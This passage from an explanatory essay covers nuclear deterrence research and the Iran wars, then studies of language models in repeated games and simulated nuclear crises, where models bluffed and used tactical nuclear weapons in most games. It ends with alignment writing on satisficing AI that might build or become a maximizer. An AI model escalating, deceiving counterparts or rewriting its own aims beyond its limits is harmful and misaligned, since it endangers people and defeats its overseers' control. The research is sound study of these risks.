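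China has meanwhile built more than 300 new silos, and by 2025 it had about 600 warheads. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired in February 2026. Lieber and Press, like Schelling, had warned that deep cuts could make a first strike easier. Without limits, a country can add targets that an attacker would have to destroy, but its rival can also add warheads to hit them.

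### Do unequal nuclear powers fight more or win more?

In *Evaluating the Nuclear Peace Hypothesis* (2009), Robert Rauchhaus compared pairs of countries over more than a century. He found that war was more likely when only one country in a pair had nuclear weapons and far less likely when both did. This fits the idea that restraint depends on the other side's ability to retaliate.

Mark Bell and Nicholas Miller challenged both results in *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict* (2015). They pointed out that Rauchhaus's estimates made war about 2.7 million times less likely between two nuclear powers. A standard statistical model can produce such a figure when a group is small and its data contain no wars. Adding one war is then enough to change the estimate greatly, and the 1999 Kargil War between India and Pakistan meets the usual threshold of 1,000 battle deaths. Using methods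 better suited to rare events, Bell and Miller found no significant difference in the risk of war among pairs of states with two, one or no nuclear powers.

They did find more low-level conflict in pairs with one nuclear power. They think this happens because countries take on wider interests after getting the bomb. Rauchhaus's result for unequal pairs is also hard to interpret because countries that expect conflict have more reason to build nuclear weapons.

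Scholars also disagree about whether having more nuclear weapons than an opponent helps a country win crises. Matthew Kroenig argues in *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve* (2013) that it does, because a country with the larger arsenal would suffer less in a nuclear war and can therefore run a greater risk of one. In the earlier example of Powell's formula, reducing the harm from a disaster from 190 to 90 would raise the highest acceptable risk from 10% to 20%.

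Kroenig studied 20 crises between nuclear powers. The side with more warheads won about half the time and the side with fewer about one time in six. He counted each pair of opponents twice, once from each side, so his 52 observations amount to only 26 contests. It is also hard to say who won some of them, such as the Cuban missile crisis, in which both sides made concessions.

Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann reached the opposite conclusion in *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail* (2013). They examined more than 200 military threats made between 1918 and 2001 to force another country to change its behavior. Threats from nuclear powers worked about a fifth of the time, and threats from other countries about a third. They argue that opponents doubt nuclear powers' threats because nuclear weapons are poor tools for seizing territory and using them would have serious consequences for the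 attacker.

Both findings could be true. Kroenig included crises in which the stronger side was defending what it already had, while Sechser and Fuhrmann looked only at demands for change. Kroenig also counted warheads in contests between nuclear powers, while most targets in the other study had no nuclear weapons. Together, the studies give little support to the idea that a stronger nuclear power can usually take what it wants by threatening a weaker country.

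### Disputes that leave no war to count

Among countries in general, wars seem somewhat more common between those of similar power. Stuart Bremer's *Dangerous Dyads* (1992), which covers 1816 to 1965, found that two countries were more likely to go to war when neither was overwhelmingly stronger. Relative power mattered less than several other conditions, such as whether the two were neighbors, allies or democracies.

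This could mean that strong countries restrain themselves towards weak ones, but weak countries may simply be giving way. In March 1939 Hitler threatened to bomb Prague, and the Czechoslovak president agreed to let the German army in. Germany took over the country without a war, so a list of wars does not include the takeover.

The invented figures below show how such cases can distort a comparison.

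| | 100 disputes between equals | 100 disputes between unequals |
|---|---|---|
| **One side gives way at once** | 20 | 70 |
| **A crisis follows** | 80 | 30 |
| **The crisis becomes a war** | 20 | 15 |

Disputes between unequals ended in war less often than disputes between equals (15% compared with 20%), but crises between unequals were more likely to become wars (50% compared with 25%). Neither comparison measures restraint by the stronger side, which may have got what it wanted in the 70 disputes that ended at once.

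The events that researchers can study are not a random sample, a problem called a selection effect. Fearon pointed out in the 1990s that it can hide the effect of military strength. If a strong defender scares off most challengers, only unusually determined ones start a crisis, and the defender's threats may then fail often. Kroenig tried to correct for selection, as did Sechser and Fuhrmann, but nobody has a full record of the challenges that countries considered and dropped.

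Selection may also help explain why strong countries lose wars more often than their strength would suggest. Ivan Arreguín-Toft's *How the Weak Win Wars* (2001) examined wars in which one side was at least five times as strong as the other. The weaker side won almost 30% of those since 1800 and about half of those since 1950. Weak countries and movements that expect to lose badly have more reason to submit, so those that fight are more likely to have some advantage, such as difficult terrain or greater willingness to suffer.

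### Iran, 2025 and 2026

Iran did not meet demands that it stop enriching uranium, and Israel attacked it on June 13, 2025. Israeli aircraft struck nuclear sites and missile bases and killed military commanders and nuclear scientists. The United States bombed three nuclear sites on June 22, and a ceasefire began two days later. More than 1,000 people died in Iran and about 30 in Israel.

Israel described the attack as preventive. Iran had just over 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, enough for about nine or ten bombs if enriched further. A bomb would have made later attacks on Iran much more dangerous. American intelligence agencies had said in March that Iran was not building one, but a preventive attacker may act on a fairly small chance that such an assessment is wrong.

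Iran's ability to punish an attack had also fallen sharply. In late 2024 Israel badly weakened Hezbollah, Iran's strongest ally, and destroyed much of Iran's air defense, and Iran's ally Bashar al-Assad lost power in Syria. This helps explain why the attack came in 2025 and not earlier, since Iran had been enriching uranium to 60% since 2021. The preventive explanation can also account for the timing, because Iran's stock of this uranium had grown by almost half between February and May. The two explanations support each other, because a state is most tempted to attack an opponent that is weak now but may soon become dangerous.

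The war also tested how well an attacker can find mobile missiles. Israel controlled much of the sky over Iran and said it had destroyed more than half of Iran's launchers, but Iran kept firing until the ceasefire. Israel could tolerate the missiles that got through because they carried conventional warheads, but it would have had to judge the risk differently if even one had been nuclear.

Iran held back when it answered the American bombing. It warned the United States before firing missiles at an American air base in Qatar, and nobody died there. This restraint may have helped end the fighting, but the United States and Israel began another war against Iran on February 28, 2026.

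The preventive explanation fits the second war less well, because the 2025 bombing had already damaged Iran's main enrichment sites. But international inspectors could no longer verify what had happened to the enriched uranium, so the attackers may still have feared a secret program. Iran's weakness is the simpler explanation, because the first war had shown that the attackers could survive Iranian retaliation.

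North Korea, like Iran, is much weaker than the United States, but it tested a nuclear weapon in 2006, and the United States has not attacked it. Nuclear weapons may not be the only reason, because North Korean artillery could already do great damage to Seoul before the test. Either way, North Korea could hurt its enemies far more than Iran could.

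## Do AI systems hold back when they play these games?

Researchers can rerun a simulated crisis under different conditions to see whether a large language model holds back, which historians cannot do with real leaders. Large language models are the AI systems behind chatbots. Developers train them on huge amounts of text and then adjust them to give helpful and harmless answers. The results come from particular versions, mainly of Claude (made by Anthropic), GPT (OpenAI) and Gemini (Google). Developers have since released newer versions, which may play differently.

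### How often models cooperate

*Playing repeated games with large language models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues) found that models such as GPT-4 did particularly well in games that reward self-interest, including the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) used the same style of instructions in a much wider comparison, covering 25 models from seven developers, 38 games and 826,990 decisions.

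In ten of the games, cooperation conflicts with private gain. Four of these are versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma, one with Axelrod's payoffs. Before each move, the model received the rules, a record of the earlier rounds and the total number of rounds, usually ten. The moves had neutral names, such as J and F, that did not reveal which one was cooperative.

Across these ten games, cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano, a small, cheap model, to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. The models differed much less in games that test coordination or competition, such as auctions.

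GPT-5 Nano and Claude Opus 4.6 faced different sets of opponents. Affonso had 16 mostly cheaper models, including GPT-5 Nano, play each other and fixed programs such as Tit for Tat. Nine larger models, including Claude Opus 4.6, played only the fixed programs, and played each game against each program just once. A model that meets many defectors has more reason to defect, but this can't explain most of the gap, because Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 93% of the time after its opponent cooperated, and GPT-5 Nano only 2% of the time.

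Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 4.5% of the time after a defection, much like Tit for Tat. Affonso calls Gemini 3 Flash a grudge-holder because it cooperated only 0.3% of the time after a defection. But Tit for Tat never cooperates right after a defection, so the 0.3% rate does not show how long Gemini 3 Flash would hold a grudge.

Cooperation rates also changed greatly between model versions. They fell from 50% in OpenAI's GPT-4o Mini to 6% in GPT-5 Mini, and rose from 8% in Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to 57% in Gemini 3 Flash. A company that upgraded its automated negotiator could therefore unintentionally make it much more or less cooperative.

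### The last-round test

When a model knows which round is the last, its choice in that round is some evidence of why it cooperates, because a player that cooperates only to protect its future payoffs should defect there. According to Affonso, people typically still cooperate in 10% to 20% of last rounds.

The table shows how often some of the models cooperated in the first, ninth and tenth rounds of ten-round games.

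| | Round 1 | Round 9 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Opus 4.6** | 100% | 56% | 57% |
| **Claude Sonnet 4.6** | 100% | 59% | 59% |
| **Claude Sonnet 4.5** | 100% | 61% | 32% |
| **Gemini 3 Pro** | 87% | 54% | 0% |
| **GPT-4.1** | 90% | 47% | 1.5% |
| **GPT-5 Nano** | 2% | 1% | 0.5% |

Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in more than half of ninth rounds and never in the tenth, so its earlier cooperation evidently depended on having more rounds to play. The reasoning that the Gemini 3 models wrote before each move is consistent with this. It often mentioned trust and reputation up to round 9, then switched to strategy and defection.

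Claude Opus 4.6 is harder to interpret. Affonso suggests that it may value cooperation for its own sake, because it still wrote about fairness and mutual benefit in the last round. But simple copying would produce the same result. Suppose 59% of its opponents cooperated in round 9. If Claude Opus 4.6 then responded as it did in the rest of the game, it would cooperate in about

0.59 × 93% + 0.41 × 4.5% = 57%

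of last rounds, which is what it did. Tit for Tat, a rule one line long, also cooperates in the last round if its opponent cooperated in the one before. Affonso accepts that these models may simply not have reasoned backwards from the last round. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did react to the ending, since its cooperation fell by almost half.

If a model defects only at the end of a game, that is good evidence that its earlier cooperation depended on expecting more rounds. Cooperating at the end is much weaker evidence that the model cares about the other player, because a model that cooperates out of habit, whether or not the game is ending, would behave the same way.

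In a one-round game, a player has no earlier move to copy. *CoopEval*, which compares ways to sustain cooperation among AI agents, reports that recent models consistently defect in such games. If the Claude models do too, a general preference for cooperating can't explain what they do in round 10.

### Cooperation that helps nobody

In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) separated habit from concern for others more sharply. In their game, six players start with 40 units each and can pay 0, 2 or 4 into a shared pool in each of ten rounds, with no refunds. If the pool falls short of 120, a catastrophe destroys everyone's remaining savings with a probability known to the players.

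In some games, the probability of catastrophe was zero, so paying in cost the player money and helped nobody. Four of the five models still paid in when playing with copies of themselves, which neither selfishness nor generosity can explain. The five models were GPT-5.6 Luna, Grok 4.20, Claude Haiku 4.5, Qwen3-235B and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite.

The models had been told that the group "must" reach the target, which might have encouraged them to pay, but more neutral wording did not reduce the payments. Most models paid less when told that only their own final payoff mattered. Even then, only GPT-5.6 Luna paid little when the risk was low and a fair share when it was high.

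When Huynh and colleagues asked separately whether contributing or keeping the money would earn more, several models answered correctly at different levels of risk. In the game, however, they contributed about the same amount at each level. They seem to have cooperated by default, largely regardless of the stakes.

### Which strategies spread

A cooperative habit is more likely to last if it scores well against the alternatives. Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) tested this by asking GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash to write complete strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, much as Axelrod's entrants had done. Each model wrote aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies on request. In simulated populations of 12 players, the types that scored well then spread until only one remained.

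The populations in the first row of the table began with four players of each type. Those in the second began with eight aggressive players and two of each remaining type, and noise reversed 10% of moves. The ranges cover the four models and three styles of instruction.

| | Aggressive type took over | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| **Equal start, no noise** | 2% to 27% of runs | 33% |
| **Aggressive majority, with noise** | 52% to 77% of runs | 67% |

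Aggressive strategies did badly when they started in equal numbers with the others. When they started as the majority and moves were noisy, they did about as well as their head start alone would predict, so the other strategies had lost most of their advantage. Because the model was told which kind of strategy to write, these results do not show which kind it would choose for itself.

Huynh and colleagues also simulated players who copy high earners. In a single group of six, copying favored the model that contributed least. In a larger population that mixed at random, a model that contributed exactly its fair share did best when the risk of catastrophe was moderate or high. Population size had a similar effect on extortion in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

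### Simulated nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Kenneth Payne (2026) gave models a contest more like the Cuban missile crisis. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games.

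Both sides moved at the same time. Each turn, a model publicly announced what it intended to do and privately chose what it would actually do, so it could bluff. It chose from 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. Eight of them were concessions. Occasionally, the simulation turned a nuclear move into a more extreme one, and only the side that made the move knew this was an accident.

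Models used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for military targets, in 95% of the games. The only exception was GPT-5.2's game against itself, in which neither side went beyond hinting at nuclear use in 40 turns. No model chose any of the eight concessions, even when losing. The mildest action any model took, returning to the positions held before the crisis, made up about 7% of all choices.

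All-out nuclear war was rare. Gemini 3 Flash chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice, when accidents escalated its lesser moves. After one side threatened or used nuclear weapons, the other backed down by choosing a milder action in only a quarter of cases.

The scoring gave the models good reason to escalate. The side that took the more extreme action gained territory from the other, and a large enough lead won the game. Fighting wore down both sides' forces, but deaths did not affect the score. The rules also gave threats against cities little weight until one side had used a nuclear weapon. Each side could see the results of earlier turns, so it could learn that extreme moves gained territory.

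The scenarios discouraged concessions too. In one, three allies would reconsider their security commitments if the leader backed down. In another, whichever side held more territory at the end would get valuable mineral deposits, and the other would get nothing. A model that never conceded in these games might still concede where a compromise was worth something.

GPT-5.2 showed restraint in games with no deadline, and it lost all four that it played against other models. It usually announced moderate actions and then took them, so its opponents learned that they could safely escalate. Claude Sonnet 4 won all six of its games against other models with no deadline. It mostly did what it announced when the stakes were low, but often went further once it turned to nuclear moves.

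GPT-5.2 won six of its eight games with a deadline. In a typical game without a deadline, its most extreme move was to send nuclear weapons to the front. With a deadline, it was to threaten the enemy's cities. In the contest over minerals, GPT-5.2 was behind on the fifteenth and last turn. It reasoned that there was "no future turn to recover", used a nuclear weapon and won. Gemini 3 Pro similarly abandoned restraint in the tenth round of Affonso's games, when it too had no future rounds to protect.

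However, the games with and without deadlines used different scenarios. Those without a deadline were about alliances or a rising power. In some of those with a deadline, the leader was told that the enemy was about to launch a nuclear attack or overthrow the government. GPT-5.2 may have been responding to these dangers as much as to the deadline. The contest over minerals is better evidence for the deadline's effect, since losing it would not have destroyed the country, but GPT-5.2 played it only twice.

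Payne suspects that GPT-5.2's restraint came from training on human feedback, which rewards a model for answers that people rate as harmless. On this view, the training made GPT-5.2 less likely to escalate, but the model could still do so in a desperate enough situation. Payne acknowledges that nobody outside OpenAI can prove this.

### Where the escalation comes from

Payne's results agreed with those of Rivera and colleagues, who reported in 2024 that several language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, tended to escalate in simpler simulated conflicts. League and Dawson, who work at the American nuclear weapons laboratory Lawrence Livermore, therefore expected escalation in their own war game, described in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (2026). They do not say which model they used.

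League and Dawson's game put two nuclear-armed countries, Red and Blue, in a crisis over a disputed border. At first the players chose their own goals, and they carried out nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. League and Dawson then gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, and the players again avoided war, this time without demonstrations. Finally, the researchers told Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and the game turned nuclear.

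League and Dawson ran each case only a few times. If half of all such games led to nuclear use, three peaceful ones in a row would still occur one time in eight. But if the true rate of nuclear use were 95%, even a few peaceful games would be surprising. Something about their game probably made escalation less likely than in Payne's.

They identify two differences that could be responsible. Their players wrote their own moves instead of choosing from a menu, and in the first two cases the players had no set goals. The table shows the results for each combination.

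| | No set goal | Set goal |
|---|---|---|
| **Players write their own moves** | No war in a few games | Nuclear use in a few games |
| **Players choose from a menu** | Not tried in either study | Nuclear use in 95% of 21 games |

The top row suggests that a set goal can cause escalation even without a menu. Red's goal was also unusually demanding, because Red had to settle the dispute on its own terms and would fail if it accepted a compromise. Huynh and colleagues offer some independent support, since telling models what to care about changed their behavior and neutral wording did not. But nobody knows how players with no set goal would behave if given Payne's menu.

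A menu of actions might lead to escalation by including moves that a player would not have thought of. Ten of the 30 actions on Payne's menu involved nuclear threats or attacks. But eight others were concessions, and no model chose any of them, so listing an action was not enough to make the models choose it.

Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie, whom League and Dawson discuss, blame escalation on the models' training text. They think it contains a lot about coercion and deterrence but comparatively little about how to calm a crisis. League and Dawson have seen models repeat history in this way in their simulations of the Napoleonic Wars, where France always invaded Russia in 1812, whatever had happened earlier in the game. But the models that twice avoided war over the border were presumably trained on similar text, so it can't make escalation inevitable.

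Payne puts more weight on the models' own dispositions. In his scenario about alliances, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash reached the level of threats against cities in a 16-turn game, while two copies of GPT-5.2 never used a nuclear weapon in 40 turns. The menu and the scenario were the same, so the difference must come from the models or from chance, which is hard to exclude with only one game for each pairing. Even if the models do differ, the game could still push them strongly towards escalation.

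League and Dawson propose an experiment to separate these causes. It would use one scenario and one fixed version of a model, and vary whether players have a set goal and whether they choose their moves from a menu. They estimate that a few hundred games would be enough. If the goal causes escalation, games with a set goal should escalate more often, with or without a menu. If the menu causes it, games with a menu should escalate more often, with or without a set goal. If all four combinations escalate equally often, the cause is more likely to be the model or the scenario.

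This experiment could not separate the effects of a model's training text from those of the later training that shapes its disposition, because a single fixed version of the model reflects both. Researchers could separate them by running the same games with a model before and after its training on human feedback. If the model escalated just as often before the feedback training as after, that training could not be the cause of the escalation.

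## Is a player who holds back a player with modest aims?

Gemini 3 Pro stopped cooperating in the last round, when it had no later points to protect. Most of the restraint described so far could also depend on what the player stood to lose. This is the main objection to using these cases as models for an agent with modest aims. In the standard theory, players who hold back are maximizers who expect to lose more by pressing than they would gain.

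None of the folk theorems requires a player who holds back to have modest aims. Benoît and Krishna show that the theorems differ mainly in the source of the threat that sustains restraint, which may be a game that never ends, a second equilibrium or a small chance that a player is irrational. The irrationality needs to appear only near the end of the game, so they suggest calling it senility.

Without the threat of retaliation, a maximizer stops holding back. Suppose B will cooperate forever, whatever A does, and δ is 0.9. If A is a maximizer, it defects in every round and gets 50 points instead of 30. If A has modest aims and no use for more than 3 points a round, it gains nothing by defecting. The two kinds of player behave alike as long as B can retaliate, so an observer can tell them apart only when B can't. Even then, a maximizer that suspects it is being tested has a reason to hold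 back.

### Restraint that takes calculation

A player may also have to search hard to find out when holding back is beneficial. A complete strategy for two rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma specifies a first move and a reply to each of the four possible results, so there are 32 strategies. Three rounds allow about two million. Neyman notes in *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata* that for 100 rounds, the number of strategies has more digits than there are letters in all the world's books.

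One can see the merits of Tit for Tat without examining every strategy, but long computer searches produced the selective restraint of the strategies that led the recent tournaments.

AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for the board game Go, searched intensely even when it won by a small margin. The player who controls more of the board wins, and AlphaGo chose moves to maximize its chance of winning, not its margin. It would choose a 99% chance of winning by half a point over a 97% chance of winning by 20. In May 2017 it beat Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player, by half a point, the smallest possible margin.

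Any win was as good as any other for AlphaGo, so it had no use for points beyond those it needed to win. Someone who thought the aim was to collect points might have called its play against Ke Jie restrained, but it examined a huge number of continuations to beat him.

### Players who ignore small gains

Some results, however, show that limited players can achieve cooperation that ordinary maximizers can't. The economist Roy Radner showed in 1980 that players who are content with almost the best payoff can cooperate in a game with a known last round. In his ε-equilibrium, no player can gain more than a small amount, ε, in average payoff per round by changing strategy.

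Suppose two players use grim trigger in a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma. Each gets 30 points. Either could get at most 32, by cooperating for nine rounds and defecting in the tenth, a gain of 0.2 points per round. Players who ignore differences of up to 0.2 points per round can therefore cooperate to the end. In a 100-round game, they need to ignore differences of only 0.02 points per round.

Benoît and Krishna report two criticisms of such models. A small average gain can add up to a large total, since 0.2 points a round comes to 200,000 points over a million rounds. Limiting the total instead avoids this problem, and players who ignore total gains of up to 2 points also cooperate throughout the ten-round game. But 2 points is a lot in the last round, where it is the difference between 3 points and 5.

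A stricter version divides the gain by the number of rounds left. Players who ignore gains of up to 0.2 points per remaining round can cooperate for 91 rounds out of 100, because a gain of 2 points spread over the last ten rounds is 0.2 points per round. They then defect in the last nine. People in experiments also tend to defect near the end, and Benoît and Krishna think models with satisficing players fit this behavior better than models that treat a short game as endless.

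The tolerance can be very small if players can vary how much they cooperate, a result that Benoît and Krishna credit to Chou and Geanakoplos. Suppose two neighbors exchange gifts for a fixed number of rounds. Each unit costs the giver 1 point and is worth 3 to the receiver, and both neighbors ignore total gains of up to 1 point. In the last round, each can give 1 unit, because keeping it would gain only 1 point. This exchange leaves each neighbor 2 points better off, and either can cancel it if the other cheats earlier. In the round before, each can therefore give 3 units, 1 because of the tolerance and 2 because of the threat. The round before that allows 9 units, and the one before that 27. The tolerance makes the last exchange possible, and the threat of losing later exchanges supports all but 1 unit of each earlier gift.

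Radner's own example was a cartel. In a paper that Daughety (2009) reprinted as *Collusive behavior in noncooperative epsilon-equilibria of oligopolies with long but finite lives*, he finds that firms content with nearly the best profits can keep a cartel going if the industry lasts long enough for the number of firms. If there are many firms and the industry is short-lived, every equilibrium is close to ordinary competition. One reason is that cheating is more tempting in a large cartel. In a textbook market with a straight-line demand curve and no production costs, cheating for one period raises a firm's profit by an eighth if there are two firms and triples it if there are ten.

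Near-optimal players therefore hold back only when the gain they pass up is small. Eliminating a rival for good can be worth far more than 2 points, and a player who passed up a gain that large would be settling for much less than the best payoff.

### Players who cannot count to the end

Neyman limits what players can remember without changing their aims. In his model, each player is an automaton, a machine with a fixed number of internal states. Its current state determines its move, and the opponent's move then determines its next state. Permanent defection needs one state, while grim trigger and Tit for Tat need two.

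Cooperating for 99 rounds and defecting in the hundredth takes 100 states, because a machine that returns to an earlier state can no longer track the round number. If each player has at most 99 states, neither can defect for the first time in the last round. The best deviation against grim trigger is then to defect in round 99, which gains 2 points in that round and loses 2 in round 100. Mutual grim trigger is therefore an equilibrium, even though the game has a known end and both players want as many points as possible.

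Cooperation can survive even if the machines have many more states than there are rounds. Neyman proved in 1985 that if each machine's limit on states is between the tenth root and the tenth power of the number of rounds, a long enough game has an equilibrium in which both players average within 0.1 points a round of the payoff from full cooperation. Players can achieve this by opening with a long, partly random exchange of moves that each must remember and repeat later. Storing those moves leaves each machine too few states to count the rounds.

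Limiting one player can be enough for cooperation. The later paper *Finitely Repeated Games with Finite Automata* requires only one of the two players' limits on machine size to grow more slowly than exponentially with the length of the game. But cooperation disappears if both machines are large enough. In a ten-round game, a machine with 1,023 states can carry out any strategy, and two players with machines that large defect from the start.

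A limited memory can also be a weakness. In matching pennies, a zero-sum game, one player wins if the two choices match and the other wins if they differ. Neyman reports a result by Elchanan Ben-Porath that a player with a somewhat larger memory gains no lasting advantage, even if its number of states is, say, the tenth power of its opponent's. But a player whose memory is exponentially larger can eventually predict the smaller machine and win almost every round. A modest limit on calculation is therefore fairly safe unless the opponent's limit is exponentially higher.

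### Players who stay with what works

Players in aspiration-based learning come closer to true satisficers. Each has an aspiration, which is a payoff it regards as good enough. A player repeats its last move if the payoff reached this level and may switch if it didn't. Its aspiration then moves towards the payoff it just received. Karandikar, Mookherjee and colleagues proved in *Evolving Aspirations and Cooperation* (1998) that two such players end up cooperating most of the time in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, provided their aspirations change slowly enough and occasionally shift at random by a small amount.

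If both players aspire to 2 points, only mutual cooperation satisfies them both. It gives each of them 3, so both stay with it. Mutual defection gives each of them 1, so both try something else. If A exploits B, A is happy with 5 points, but B gets 0 and soon defects, which makes A dissatisfied too.

Slow change matters because a player whose aspiration falls to 1 will settle for mutual defection. If B's aspiration moves 1% of the way towards each payoff, A would have to cheat B 69 times in a row to lower it from 2 to 1, but only once if it moves halfway each time. If players have settled for too little, the random shifts help them start searching again. Karandikar and colleagues also apply the model to coordination games, where the players mainly need to choose matching moves.

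*Learning To Cooperate in a Social Dilemma* (Stimpson and Goodrich, 2003) extended the method to more players and more choices. Each player divided some units between itself and the group, without knowing the payoffs or what the others had done. A score of 1 meant full cooperation, and 0 meant everyone kept everything. Pairs of satisficers scored close to 1 when they had few options and somewhat less when they had many. With ten players and several options, the average fell towards 0.5. Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action from past rewards, usually led to mutual selfishness.

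The satisficers did well partly because they started with high aspirations. In the tests with pairs, their initial aspirations were between 1.5 and 2, above the score of 1 that full cooperation would bring. They rejected worse arrangements while their aspirations slowly fell. If they had started with low aspirations, they would have settled for the first poor result.

### Manipulating a satisficer

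Against opponents who always defected, Stimpson and Goodrich's satisficers usually learned to defect too. A more skilful opponent can do better by manipulating a satisficer's aspirations. In *Satisficing Multi-Agent Learning*, Crandall and Goodrich (2008) call this "pumping" and demonstrate it with a zero-sum game. These are the satisficer's payoffs.

| | Opponent plays a | Opponent plays b |
|---|---|---|
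| **Satisficer plays A** | 4 | −9 |
| **Satisficer plays B** | 3 | 2 |

The satisficer can guarantee itself 2 points a round by always playing B. Once it has settled on B, the opponent switches to a for a while, and earning 3 points a round raises the satisficer's aspiration. The opponent then returns to b. The satisficer now finds 2 points disappointing and starts to experiment, losing 9 points when it tries A. After enough losses its aspiration falls, it settles on B again, and the opponent can repeat the cycle.

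Slower learning reduces the damage because the aspiration stays closer to the long-run average. Crandall and Goodrich's exploiter had an unrealistic advantage, since it had access to the satisficer's aspiration and next move. In a slightly larger game, an ordinary learning program without this information also learned to exploit a satisficer, but it failed when the satisficer's aspiration changed ten times more slowly. A satisficer in that game can also settle permanently for less than it could have guaranteed itself if its aspiration falls too far.

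Crandall and Goodrich fix this with a modified program, SALT, that learns to shift its aspirations towards high payoffs. Its average payoff is very likely to end up at least close to what its safest single action guarantees, whatever its opponents do. It also cooperates well with copies of itself in most games.

That guarantee protects the satisficer from the worst payoffs but still allows a bad bargain. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the safest action guarantees only 1 point a round. B averaged 1.5 in the earlier arrangement, where A exploited B on half of the rounds, so the guarantee would not rule that arrangement out.

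### How modest aims widen the bargain

In the bargaining model of war, modest aims can also help rivals agree. In the earlier example, two equals disputed territory worth 1 point, and the fighting itself would have taken 0.1 points from each. Both preferred peace if A's share was between 0.4 and 0.6. This assumed linear utility, meaning each extra piece of land was worth as much as the last.

Suppose instead that a share x of the land is worth √x to A. A quarter of the land is worth 0.5, and all of it is worth 1. A utility function like this, in which each addition is worth less than the one before, is called concave. War is still worth 0.5 × 1 − 0.1 = 0.4 to A, but a share of only 0.16 is now worth the same.

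| | A's shares that both sides prefer to war |
|---|---|
| **Both have linear utility** | 0.40 to 0.60 |
| **Only A has concave utility** | 0.16 to 0.60 |
| **Both have concave utility** | 0.16 to 0.84 |

War is a gamble that leaves a player with everything or nothing, so a player who gets most of the benefit from a small share has little reason to risk that share for the rest.

A firm ceiling has an even larger effect when A is strong. Suppose A has a 90% chance of winning. With linear utility, A demands at least 0.8 of the territory. If A has no use for more than 0.3, and smaller shares are worth proportionally less, it will accept as little as 0.24. B keeps most of the land despite being weak, which a threat of retaliation could not have achieved.

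But A will hold back only if it also expects to keep its share. Suppose A already has the 0.3 it wants, values keeping it at 1, and is certain to win a war at a cost of 0.1. War is then worth 0.9 to A, and peace is worth 1 minus the chance that B will later seize A's share. If A puts that chance above 10%, it attacks, even though it wants no more land.

### When the opponent knows

Concave utility widens the range of possible deals by adding deals that are worse for A. If B knows this and can make a final offer, it will offer A 0.16 of the territory instead of 0.4. A also does worse if they bargain on more equal terms. John Nash proposed that bargainers settle on the division that maximizes the product of their gains over having no deal. Under this rule, A gets half the territory if both sides have linear utility, but 0.36 if only A's utility is concave.

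Exploitation can even bring back the risk of war. In the earlier two-round example, A's chance of winning fell from 90% to 40%, and A attacked because war was worth 1.7 and peace at most 1.5. Suppose A wants only 0.3 of the territory in each round. If B lets A have that much in both rounds, peace is worth 2, so A has no reason to attack. But in the second round, B could keep the peace by offering just 0.09 of the territory, which is worth 0.3 to A. If A expects this, peace is worth at most 1.3, less than war, so A attacks while it is still strong.

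A might protect itself by refusing any share below, say, 0.5. B prefers half the territory to war, so it would accept this if it believed A. But B has reason to doubt A, because a share of 0.3 is worth about 0.55 to A, more than the 0.4 it expects from war, and A would take that share if it could reconsider. The limit works only if A cannot or will not reconsider, like Schelling's soldier who has burned the bridge behind him.

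If B knows that a satisficer is built to reject any offer below 0.5, the satisficer can get more than a maximizer with the same tastes that considers each offer as it comes.

The limit is also dangerous, because two sides that each insist on 0.55 will fight. B may misunderstand A's limit or have one of its own. In this example, insisting on half is better for A than accepting 0.36 only if B is at least about 65% likely to agree. A firm limit can make up for much of what a player loses by having modest aims, but only if it leaves the opponent a deal worth accepting and the opponent knows about it.

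### Would a satisficing AI stay that way?

An AI system that could rewrite itself or build other systems might not keep its limited aims. LessWrong's entry on mild optimization considers a satisficer that accepts any plan with at least a 95% chance of success. It would accept a plan with a 99.999999% chance, however extreme, and it would also accept building a maximizer to do the job or becoming one itself. Its present way of thinking is acceptable to it, but so are others. Stuart Armstrong, an alignment researcher, made a stronger claim in the title of a 2011 post, *Satisficers want to become maximisers*.

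The argument shows that a satisficer may build a maximizer, not that it must. An adversary could make this more likely. Suppose 1,000 plans meet the satisficer's standard, 10 of them involve building a maximizer, and the satisficer picks one at random. It then has a 1% chance of building a maximizer. If an opponent blocks 980 of the other 990 plans, the chance rises to 50%, because 10 of the 20 remaining plans involve building a maximizer.

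A quantilizer is more stable. If it picks at random from the best 1% of the outcomes that some ordinary way of acting might produce, it makes any given outcome at most 100 times as likely as that way of acting would. A one-in-a-million chance of building a maximizer therefore rises to at most one in 10,000. But the same limit applies to good moves, so if an effective defense against a rival is just as unusual, the quantilizer will hardly ever find it.

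SatisfIA, a research project on AI designs that do not maximize, gives the agent an exact target instead of a minimum. Its designers point out that an agent seeking at least a certain amount would "still be happy to maximize", whereas their agent tries to make the expected result equal the target. They also want people to program the decision rule directly, so that training can't change it.

In one of SatisfIA's examples, an agent shops for apples, which the market sells in packs of three. If the target is 5 apples, the agent can buy two packs with a probability of 2/3 and one pack otherwise, for an average of 5. In general, the agent works out the highest and lowest averages it could achieve. It can meet any target between them on average by choosing randomly, with suitable probabilities, between an action that would overshoot and one that would fall short.

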